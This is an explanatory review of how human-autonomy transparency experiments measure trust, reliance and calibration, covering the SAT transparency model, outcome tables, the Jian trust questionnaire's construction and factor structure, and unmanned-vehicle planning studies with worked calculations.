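# Measuring trust calibration and reliance in human-autonomy transparency experiments

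## What trust, reliance and calibration mean in these experiments

Transparency experiments test how people work with an automated or autonomous agent when its display shows more or less of what the agent plans, why, and what it expects to happen. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people operate technical systems, run many of these experiments in simulators, often for the military, which wants one person to be able to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. The agent recommends a course of action, and a human operator accepts or overrides it. Since the agent is sometimes wrong, an operator who accepts every recommendation will carry out its mistakes, while one who dismisses its recommendations will lose much good advice. Researchers hope that showing people the agent's plans and reasons will lead them to trust and use it about as much as its reliability justifies.

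Trust calibration is hard to measure, partly because researchers use trust, reliance and compliance in more than one sense. The most obvious measure, how often the operator agrees with the agent, can also mislead, because an operator who cannot tell good advice from bad can score perfectly by accepting all of it.

### A typical experiment

Most of the experiments have similar designs. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five studies for Australia's defence research organisation. In three of them, the operator had to follow or reject an agent's recommendation. In two of those three, the operator supervises a group of unmanned vehicles. The operator first receives four messages, two of them relevant to the task, about patrols, vehicle status and the commander's wishes. Then a mission arrives,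 and the agent offers two plans and recommends one. The operator weighs speed, sensor coverage and what each vehicle can do, and picks a plan. Typically the software logs the choice and the decision time, which is the time between recommendation and response, and the operator fills in a trust questionnaire, often a version of the one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000).

The experimenters vary the display. The barest version shows only the agent's plan. A fuller version adds the agent's reasons, for instance in a text box beside a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stand for speed, coverage and so on. A still fuller version might add a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Three of Bhaskara's five studies based these versions on the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation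 Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 adds the agent's projection of what will happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

Displays with the same transparency label can show different information. Bhaskara sorted the conditions of all five studies into low, medium, high and sometimes very high transparency. "High" meant a statement of uncertainty in one study, predicted outcomes in three, and only the age of the report behind the recommendation in the other. Comparing trust scores across these studies therefore partly means comparing different information.

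The other quantity needed is the agent's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are right, which experimenters usually set by choosing the trials. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) did this with loan applications in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their model picked the better decision 85% of the time, but for the test they selected 12 applications on which it was right 8 times and wrong 4 times, so the 121 people they recruited online saw an agent with a reliability of 66.7%. Such control, which a real deployment would seldom allow, lets researchers know for every trial whether participants should have accepted the advice.

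### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Much of this work uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Some earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the state of vulnerability itself. To reach their definition, Lee and See organised these earlier ones using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance, the act of using what the agent provides, as a behaviour.

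Many things besides trust affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. If researchers defined trust as the act of accepting advice, they would record the effect of any of these influences as a change in trust.

People may also rely on a system they think little of because they have to, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. They add that people may trust a system highly mainly because it tends to agree with them. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with records of what people did, and trust scores often predict reliance poorly. Some designs can measure only one of the two. In one study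 that Bhaskara reviewed, the operator watched a simulated autonomous squad member negotiate obstacles and answered questions about its status and reasoning. The study could measure trust but not this kind of reliance, because the operator had no recommendation to accept or refuse.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A trust score is hard to interpret without knowing how much trust the agent warrants. Lee and See describe three ways the two can correspond. One is calibration, the match between a person's trust and the agent's actual capability. They graph it with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and what they call distrust lies below it.

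Chen and colleagues point out that a more transparent display should not always raise trust, because people should trust an agent less when the display makes it clear that the agent is unreliable. Researchers therefore can't judge whether a rise in average trust from one display to another is a success or a failure until they compare it with the agent's reliability.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an agent is right 50% of the time on one mission, 70% on the next and 90% on a third, and an operator who rates trust from 0 to 100 gives it 68, 70 and 72. Resolution is poor because trust rose by only 4 points while accuracy rose by 40 percentage points, even though trust looks well calibrated on average.

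Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of the agent or to its capability at a particular time. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the agent's route planning but doubt its target recognition, while a less discerning operator holds a single opinion of the whole system. High temporal specificity means that trust follows the agent's capability from moment to moment, dropping when fog obscures the sensors' view and recovering when the fog lifts.

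These distinctions affect what an experiment can measure. A design with one fixed reliability cannot show resolution across reliability levels, because the agent's overall capability never changes. A single questionnaire at the end of the session cannot show temporal specificity. Even calibration, the simplest of the three, needs trust and reliability on a common scale, and a rating of 5.6 out of 7 is not the same as expecting the agent to be right 80% of the time. The percentage of times the operator went along with the agent can be compared with the agent's reliability without using ratings, but it measures behaviour rather than trust.

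Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers now commonly measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting agreements, although the two are different ideas. Their larger complaint is that calibration assumes a settled question with a known right answer. They imagine a hiker who asks for advice at a fork in the trail and is correctly told that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter when a storm breaks, slips and is hurt. The advice was right about distance, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol grant that calibration is useful where the problem is well defined, and a simulated mission with one correct plan meets that condition. Their objection matters when someone applies the results to a real command post, where nobody may ever learn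 which plan was better.

### Misuse, disuse and the response to alarms

The terms for the behavioural side are older. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

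People respond to a warning device both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), called these two responses compliance and reliance. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already raised the idea as a possible interpretation of experimental results. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no precautions while it is silent. A driver in a convoy with a threat detector complies by stopping when it goes off, and relies on it by driving on without scanning the roadside while it is quiet. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed threats to reduce reliance, so a single figure for "use of the device" can hide opposite changes in the two.

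An agent that proposes a plan on every trial is never silent in this way, and in research on such agents "reliance" usually has the wider sense of acting on whatever the agent proposes. Chen and colleagues suggest a third use, in which reliance could be a matter of how many sources the operator consults, and compliance is whether the operator then adopts the advice. High reliance would mean looking only at the agent's output, so an operator who reads only the agent's reports and rarely follows them would be high on reliance and low on compliance. That description would make no sense in Meyer's terms, so it is worth checking which definition a published "reliance" score is based on.

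### The four outcomes of a recommendation

When the agent recommends something and the operator accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Correct acceptance ("proper use", "hit") | Wrong rejection ("disuse", "miss") |
| Agent is wrong | Wrong acceptance ("misuse", "false alarm") | Correct rejection ("proper disuse") |

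The names in quotation marks come from Chen and colleagues' published version. Some are Parasuraman and Riley's, and others come from signal detection theory, a statistical method that measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case separately from their general tendency to favour one answer. "False alarm" is easy to misread because here it means that the operator accepted bad advice, whereas in the literature on warning devices it means that the device went off without cause.

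Reliance is appropriate in a given case if the outcome falls in the top-left or bottom-right cell. Chen and colleagues add a fifth outcome for tasks with many possible actions, in which the operator rightly overrides the agent but then takes a different wrong action. Having only two plans, one of them correct, conveniently rules this out, because every correct rejection is then also a correct decision.

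Their table also pairs wrong acceptances with overtrust and wrong rejections with distrust, but the behaviour alone doesn't show how much the operator trusts the agent. By Lee and See's own argument, a busy operator may accept a bad plan without trusting the agent much. And an operator who knows only that the agent is right 80% of the time does best to accept every recommendation. That operator will wrongly accept a recommendation on a fifth of the trials, and each one will count as misuse, even though the policy was sound and the trust perfectly calibrated. Operators can tell bad recommendations from good ones only if something on the screen or in the surroundings distinguishes them, and providing that information is much of the purpose of a transparent display.

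### Two operators with the same agreement rate

In a hypothetical task with two options, an agent makes 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right. Operator A accepts 72 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong rejections | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong acceptances | 8 | 16 |
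| Correct rejections | 12 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 68 |

Both operators agreed with the agent 80% of the time, which is how often it was right, so both are perfectly calibrated if we only compare agreement with reliability. But A accepted 90% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, so A could to some extent tell them apart. B accepted 80% of each, so B's decisions did not distinguish between them. B would have made 12 more correct decisions in every 100 by accepting all the advice.

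Psychologists call B's pattern probability matching, and it is common. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to the alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing else indicates which ones, a person who always responds is right on 75% of them, while a person who responds to a random 75% is right on only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. This calculation treats a needless response and an ignored true alarm as equally bad, which they are not in a cockpit. A response rate that tracks reliability this closely shows that people have learned roughly how reliable the device is, but not that they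 know when to believe it.

The same arithmetic gives B's score. If an operator accepts a share *q* of recommendations regardless of their quality, and the agent's reliability is *p*, the expected share of correct decisions is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This rises with *q* whenever *p* is above one half. In *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, Schöffer and colleagues conclude that people can make more correct decisions by following the agent more blindly. They also note that two changes to a display might improve accuracy equally while moving agreement in opposite directions. For example, if B starts accepting 90% of all recommendations, B makes 74 correct decisions. If B instead keeps accepting 64 right recommendations but catches six more of the wrong ones, B also makes 74 correct decisions, but agreement falls from 80% to 74%. Only in the second case has B become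 better at spotting errors. The number of correct decisions therefore cannot replace the four cells either, and in a later paper, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schöffer and colleagues insist on keeping reliance and decision quality separate.

The agreement rate has another defect, which is that some of the agreement would have happened anyway. An operator who had already settled on Plan A before the agent recommended it has not relied on anything. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by counting only disagreements. They define the level of reliance as

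$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

the probability that the final choice *a* is the AI's recommendation, given that the AI's recommendation differs from the human one. To compute it, a researcher has to know what the human judgement was without the agent, and an experiment that records only the operator's response to the agent does not supply that. Even then, *γ* is the amount of reliance and leaves open whether it fell on the right occasions. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of the plain agreement rate, which 8 of their 22 studies reported.

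An agreement rate alone doesn't determine how accurate a person's decisions are. Jakubik and colleagues worked out the limits for an agent that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. The person would be right on every decision if they overrode the agent only when it was wrong, but on just a third of decisions if they overrode it only when it was right. For the agent with 80 right recommendations out of 100, an operator who agrees 80% of the time can make anywhere from 60 to 100 correct decisions. This range is as wide as it can be when agreement equals reliability, and it narrows as agreement rises above that point.

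A mismatch between an operator's agreement rate and the agent's accuracy still proves that the operator made mistakes, because an operator who made none would agree with the agent exactly as often as it was right. If the agent is right 80% of the time, an operator who agrees 95% of the time must have accepted at least 15 wrong recommendations in every 100, and one who agrees 60% of the time must have rejected at least 20 right ones. At 80% agreement, neither conclusion follows, and we can tell A from B only by counting the cases in each of the four cells.

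## The Jian trust questionnaire

Counting acceptances and rejections shows what operators do with an agent's advice, but to learn what they think of the agent, experimenters usually ask them. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) identifies the questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury as the most widely used for this purpose. It has 12 statements about "the system", each rated on a seven-point scale, and it goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey.

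### From words to statements

Earlier questionnaires took their questions from theory. One included questions about how predictable and dependable a source of advice was, because a study of close relationships had found that both qualities mattered between partners. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted to start from the words people associate with trust. They also wanted to test the common assumption that distrust is the opposite of trust, noting that comfort and discomfort had turned out to involve quite different things.

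Jian and colleagues began with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also wrote their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied more words. The team dropped words that most of the students thought irrelevant and words on which they disagreed, such as "assertion", leaving 96 words.

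Next, 120 people from the university rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust in general, some for trust between people, and some for trust between people and automated systems. The team averaged the ratings for each word and found a strong negative correlation between the trust and distrust averages (−.95 for automated systems). They concluded that trust and distrust lie on one dimension and that one questionnaire could cover both.

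That correlation was calculated across words, though. It shows that a word that suggests trust, such as "loyalty", also counts against distrust. Nobody in the study had used or rated a particular machine, so the word ratings don't show whether operators who trust an agent more also distrust it correspondingly less.

In the last stage, the team kept the 15 words most positively related to trust and the 15 most negatively related to it. Thirty new participants, ten for each kind of trust, rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. A cluster analysis then grouped the words they had rated as similar. This analysis produces a tree, and the researcher chooses where to cut it into groups. The team aimed for about as many groups as an earlier analysis had suggested (11 to 13), so the number of questionnaire items was partly their choice. They wrote one statement for each of the 12 resulting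 clusters.

| Item | Words in the cluster | Statement | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheat, phony, misleading, betray, falsity, lie, deception | The system is deceptive | distrust |
| 2 | steal, sneaky | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | distrust |
| 3 | distrust, suspicion, mistrust | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | distrust |
| 4 | beware | I am wary of the system | distrust |
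| 5 | harm, cruel | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | distrust |
| 6 | confidence, assurance | I am confident in the system | trust |
| 7 | security | The system provides security | trust |
| 8 | integrity, honor | The system has integrity | trust |
| 9 | loyalty, fidelity | The system is dependable | trust |
| 10 | love, friendship, trustworthy, reliability, promise, honesty | The system is reliable | trust |
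| 11 | entrust | I can trust the system | trust |
| 12 | familiarity | I am familiar with the system | trust |

Some of these translations are loose. For example, "The system is reliable" represents love and friendship as well as reliability. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website where experts assess questionnaires used in research on people and robots, criticized the original article for not reporting how the words were turned into statements. They also found it unclear whether anyone had tested the statements themselves before publication. The scale met 6 of their 13 criteria, and its failures included having no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity.

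The reviewers also noticed that the clusters behind the items look like those for trust between people. They do match the tree diagram labelled human-human in the 1998 report, but its caption was probably swapped with the one for machines. Jian and colleagues write in the text that "fidelity" paired with "loyalty" for machines and stood alone for people, while the diagrams show the reverse.

Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal. They suggested validating it by having people work with a system whose quality declines and checking whether their ratings and their use of the system fall together.

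### Scoring

The 1998 report prints the form without a scoring rule. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, take the rule from the 2000 article. The researcher reverses the five distrust items, so that an answer of 2 becomes 6, and adds up all twelve. If $x_i$ is the answer to item *i*, the score is

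$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5}(8 - x_i) + \sum_{i=6}^{12} x_i,$$

which runs from 12 to 84. Many researchers divide by 12 to get back to the seven-point range.

The summed score treats trust and lack of distrust as interchangeable. If an operator rates each of the seven trust items one point higher after a second session, but also rates the distrust items seven points higher in total, the score stays the same even though the operator now reports both more trust and more distrust. Whether this matters depends on how often real answers move this way, which factor analysis can help determine.

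Item 12 is odd because familiarity with the system raises the trust score. People can be very familiar with a system they know to be bad, and in an experiment with repeated sessions they become more familiar with the agent whatever they think of it.

### One factor or two

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that would explain why answers to some items rise and fall together. If trust and distrust were two ends of one dimension, a single quantity should account for all twelve items after researchers reverse-score the distrust items.

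Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008), in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, had 60 students do a monitoring task with an automated aid and fill in the scale after each of three trials. According to Wright and colleagues, Spain's team compared a one-factor model with two two-factor models, one that treated trust and distrust as unrelated and one that let them correlate. The model with two correlated factors fitted best.

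Wright and colleagues returned to the question with data from six army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. The data included 503 usable questionnaires from 91 people. One study supplied 213 of these because its participants filled in the form repeatedly. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the team ran the analysis twice, once on all the questionnaires and once on only the first from each person.

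| | All questionnaires | One per person |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questionnaires | 503 | 91 |
| Variance explained by the first factor | 60% | 68% |
| Variance explained by the second factor | 16% | 12% |
| Correlation between the factors | .56 | .69 |
| Chi-square (43 degrees of freedom) | 197.2 | 67.6 |
| *p* | < .001 | .010 |

The analysis found two factors in both datasets, with items 1 to 5 on one and items 6 to 12 on the other. The correlations between the factors are positive because the team had reversed the distrust items beforehand. A correlation of .69 means that the two factors share a little under half their variance (.69² ≈ .48), and one of .56 means they share a little under a third. People who trusted the agent more tended to distrust it less, but the relationship was much weaker than the −.95 from the word ratings would suggest. The correlation based on one questionnaire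 per person avoids repeated answers from the same people, but it describes their first ratings, when they may not yet have had reason to separate the agent's merits from its faults.

Two factors probably describe the answers better than one, but they don't describe them especially well, although Wright and colleagues write that the two-factor model fits both datasets well. Their chi-square test is significant for both datasets, which ordinarily indicates misfit. The test checks whether the model could have produced the observed correlations apart from sampling error. With 503 questionnaires even a trivial discrepancy can reach significance, so researchers usually report other indices as well. One of them, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), allows for sample size and can be calculated from the published figures. It is about .08 in both datasets, above the .06 that McGrath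 and colleagues cite as the limit for good fit.

The team deleted questionnaires as contradictory if at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers. This removes people who ticked boxes without reading, but it also removes anyone who felt strong trust and strong distrust at once, and such people would support a two-factor view.

The second factor may reflect how the items are worded rather than a separate attitude of distrust. All five distrust items are unfavourable to the system, and all seven trust items are favourable. If some people shy away from harsh statements, or misread them, answers to the five unfavourable items would correlate whatever those people felt about the agent. McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, say they can't rule this out. No analysis of these twelve items could, because there are no unfavourable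 trust items or favourable distrust items to compare. A researcher would need to add unfavourable statements about trust, such as "I would hesitate to depend on the system", and see whether they grouped with the trust items or the distrust items.

### A transparency experiment scored both ways

To see whether separate scores are more informative, Wright and colleagues rescored an experiment on transparency. Twenty participants worked with an agent that classified people in a simulation as threats or not. Each participant completed four scenarios of about 16 minutes, each with a different display. The simplest display showed the agent's classifications without reasons. Another included its reasons, and a third also showed what the agent had inferred from the participant's input. With the fourth, the participant had to fill in missing reasons before making the identification.

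The last column below applies the standard scoring rule to the published averages for the trust and distrust items.

| Display | Trust items | Distrust items | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifications only | 4.67 | 2.42 | 5.05 |
| Reasons | 4.97 | 2.23 | 5.30 |
| Reasons and what the agent inferred | 5.16 | 2.14 | 5.45 |
| Participant fills in reasons | 4.50 | 2.55 | 4.90 |

With the single score, the overall difference between displays had a *p* value of .051, which the team call significant although it is just above the usual .05 threshold. Scores were clearly lower when participants had to fill in reasons than when the agent showed what it had inferred (*p* < .01), and somewhat lower than when it showed only its reasons (*p* < .05). Showing reasons made no reliable difference compared with the barest display.

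They then entered trust and distrust as separate scores in one analysis and found a significant interaction (*p* < .05), meaning that the gap between them varied across displays. They take this as evidence that splitting the scale gives more insight. But reversing the distrust items and adding them is much the same as subtracting them, so the single score already measures that gap, weighted seven to five. The *p* of .051 in one analysis and the *p* just under .05 in the other therefore come from tests of nearly the same quantity.

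The separate scores show that the drop came more from the trust items (0.66 points between the highest and lowest displays) than from the distrust items (0.41). But the separate scores are less precise, so the difference that was clear with the single score became marginal for trust (*p* < .06), and distrust did not differ reliably between any of the displays. The same analysis averages trust with unreversed distrust, so a rise in one cancels a fall in the other. Wright and colleagues are therefore mistaken to conclude from its lack of a general effect of display that transparency had no effect on trust.

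Their other argument for separate scores is that trust correlated with participants' impressions of the agent's reliability in all four scenarios, but distrust in only one. With 20 people, a correlation must exceed about .44 to be significant, so a moderate true correlation would often fall short of that. Distrust scores were also bunched near the bottom of the range, which weakens any correlation. A fair test would compare the two sets of correlations directly, in a larger sample.

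Reporting both subscores alongside the total requires no extra data and shows readers which set of items changed. With samples as small as those in many transparency experiments, a change may be detectable in the total but not in either subscore.

### Skewed answers and altered forms

The printed form lists all five distrust statements before the first favourable one, so people consider whether the system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful before they consider whether it is dependable. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested whether the survey itself could bias the answers, and found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered.

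If the questionnaire adds half a point to everyone's score, the difference between two displays in a transparency experiment stays the same. But an average of 5 out of 7 would then be weak evidence that people thought well of the agent, and scores that start high leave less room for a better display to raise them.

*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated survey by altering its components. Experimenters often modify the Jian questionnaire, as they did in the target-recognition study and some of the studies of unmanned vehicles. Small edits, such as replacing "the system" with "the agent", seem harmless, but dropping or reordering items makes it risky to compare averages across experiments.

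### Validation with written scenarios, and a short form

McGrath and colleagues tested the scale on 540 people in the United States, in two studies of 270. Participants read a short story about an agent rather than using one, then rated their trust in it and said whether they would follow its recommendations. In one story, a virtual assistant helps choose a phone plan. Some readers learned that the last plan it suggested had poor reception and too little data, and tied them to a six-month contract. In the second study, the assistant's failing was dishonesty, as it had listed sponsors' plans first without saying so. Other stories involved a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app and a flight-booking app.

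The scale detected these differences easily. For the phone assistant, average trust was 3.38 when it had performed badly and 5.03 when it had performed well, a gap of 1.9 standard deviations. Across all the stories, the gaps ranged from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, whereas the largest difference between displays in the target-recognition study was about 0.6. So although the scale can distinguish a good assistant from an awful one, it may not be sensitive enough to distinguish two displays of the same agent.

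Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. Together with other variables, such as general willingness to trust machines, they accounted for at least 70% of the variation in these intentions. That figure makes the scale look more predictive than it is, because "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are nearly the same question, and people answered both within minutes of each other. The authors acknowledge that intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour.

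Although they found two factors, McGrath and colleagues average all twelve items, partly because the items are so consistent with one another. Their measure of consistency, Cronbach's alpha, was .94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Alpha can't settle the matter. For *k* items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, its standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

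If the five distrust items correlated at .75 with one another, the seven trust items did the same, and items from different groups correlated at only .40, the average correlation over all 66 pairs would be .56, giving an alpha of .94. Two clearly separate groups of items can therefore produce an alpha this high.

Since twelve questions take too long to ask repeatedly during a task, the team also made a three-item version. They kept the items that best tracked the total score and people's intentions: "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". The familiarity item had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale, at .33 to .39.

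In two more studies, with 182 and 180 people, half of the participants answered the full scale and half the short one. Both versions distinguished good phone assistants from bad ones. When the assistants differed in performance, the short form separated them by 2.1 standard deviations and the full scale by 1.6. The badly performing assistant averaged 3.45 on the full scale but 2.66 on the short one. A likely reason is that participants thought it incompetent but not deceitful, so the reversed distrust items, which the short form lacks, raised its average on the full scale. The short form suits researchers who want to follow changes in confidence, provided they don't compare its averages with those of the full scale.

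### Other questionnaires and single ratings

McGrath and colleagues cite a count of 30 scales for trust in technology, plus many single questions that researchers invented for individual studies. The scales differ in what they include. Wojton, Porter and colleagues developed the Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST) and tried it on people with military ties and on civilians. It also has two factors, but they are understanding of the system and the system's performance, and neither corresponds to distrust.

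That division is useful for transparency research because a display that explains the agent's reasoning ought to improve understanding, but people's opinion of the agent's performance might stay the same or drop. Anyone who combined the two ratings would report a rise in trust when people only felt better informed. Participants may also feel informed without being so, so a test of what they know about the agent would still be necessary.

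*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to Lee and See's account of trust. The analysis found two constructs across the two questionnaires. Experiments may therefore disagree as much because of their questionnaires as because of their displays.

Another concern is whether questionnaires made for simple automation suit agents that work as team members. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from this concern and suggests that surveys for human teams or for automation may miss some of what happens when people and agents work together. The same issue of the proceedings carries a corrigendum to the paper, so anyone citing its results should check the correction.

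Longer questionnaires are not necessarily more sensitive. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a scenario where a robot screened people for COVID-19, and all three detected changes in trust equally well. A single question is also quick enough to ask repeatedly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people marked their trust on a line after each of 40 trials of a memory task. The 12-item Jian scale would have required 480 answers from each person. A single rating can't show whether trust and distrust changed separately, and there are no other items to offset a careless mark, though much of that noise averages out over 40 ratings per person.

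### What a score can be compared with

These instruments can all show that one group reported more trust than another, or that the same people reported more trust than before. None of them measures calibration by itself, because that requires trust and reliability to be on a common scale, and no point on the Jian scale corresponds to a level of reliability. For example, someone gets the lowest score by answering "extremely" to every distrust item and "not at all" to every trust item, but this doesn't mean they expect the agent to be right 0% of the time.

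Converting the seven-point scale to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, doesn't help. People who read the same story about the phone assistant's poor performance would then have trusted it at 41% if they got the full questionnaire and 28% if they got the short one.

So a higher score isn't evidence of better calibration. For instance, we can't tell from the ratings in the target-recognition study whether filling in the reasons made participants suitably sceptical of the agent or too distrustful of it.

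An experimenter who varies the agent's reliability can at least check whether scores rise and fall with it, which tests resolution without needing a common scale. Experimenters can also ask people what percentage of the agent's recommendations they think are right. If they answer 70% for an agent that is right 80% of the time, they have underestimated it by ten percentage points. But that answer is a belief about the agent rather than trust itself. An operator can estimate the agent's accuracy correctly and still feel uneasy about handing over the decision.

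## Correct acceptances and rejections in unmanned vehicle planning

Researchers can judge calibration from what operators do, which avoids converting ratings into percentages. Two transparency experiments did this using a simplified version of IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project on defending a military base with unmanned air, land and water vehicles. In IMPACT, the operator calls a "play", as in American football, and an agent chooses which vehicles to send and their routes. In the experiments, the operators were college students and the agent was simulated.

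### A preferred plan and a backup

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant had six vehicles and 24 missions. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. Plan A was right in five of every eight missions and Plan B in the other three, so the agent's reliability was 62.5%. The agent made mistakes because it lacked information that participants had, such as a change in what the commander wanted.

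Suppose the commander has asked for a discreet search, but the agent hasn't received that message and recommends the fastest boat. A participant who sees only the plan has to guess why the agent chose that boat. If the display gives speed as the reason, the participant can more easily see that the choice conflicts with the commander's request. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by developers of the SAT model, argues more generally that operators who can see which constraints the agent considered can tell when one of them no longer matters.

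Each participant did a block of eight missions with each of three displays: one with the plans alone, one that added the agent's reasons, and one that also showed what the agent was uncertain about.

The researchers scored the choices with two rates:

$$\text{proper use} = \frac{\text{correct acceptances}}{\text{missions where Plan A is right}}$$

$$\text{correct rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{missions where Plan A is wrong}}$$

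With only two plans, anyone who failed to reject a wrong Plan A accepted it, so these rates determine all four cells of the outcome table. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, report that misuse and disuse both fell with the two fuller displays, but both decreases follow directly from the rise in the two rates.

Bhaskara reports the average rates for the two more detailed displays and the size of the increase over the least detailed one. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates, with five correct plans and three incorrect ones per block.

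| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Correct decisions | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Showing the agent's reasons significantly raised the rates of both proper use and correct rejection. Adding uncertainty information barely changed proper use but significantly raised correct rejections, by another 14 points. Bhaskara suggests that this information encouraged people to question the agent and reject its bad plans. General doubt can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made people reject more good plans too.

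The agreement rate does not show any of this. It stayed between 63% and 67%, close to the agent's reliability, so comparing only those two figures would suggest that participants were well calibrated from the start. Yet with the least detailed display, they did only slightly better than if they had always accepted Plan A, which would have been correct on 62.5% of missions.

### What a rise in both rates can show

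The 2018 review concludes that trust was best calibrated with the fullest display, meaning that people complied with the agent when it was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong. On this reasoning, misuse comes from too much trust and disuse from too little, so if both decline, people's trust must be closer to what the agent deserves on each mission. Barnes and colleagues likewise hold that researchers can measure trust as an attitude or as a behaviour, and they count misuse and disuse as the behavioural measure.

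This is partly right, since participants did get better at telling good plans from bad. They can't simply have become more willing to accept advice, because they would then have accepted more of the wrong plans too. If someone's choices have nothing to do with which plan is better, the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection add up to 100% on average, whether that person accepts everything (100% and 0%) or tosses a coin (50% and 50%). In the experiment, the rates added up to 131%, 154% and 170% for the three displays.

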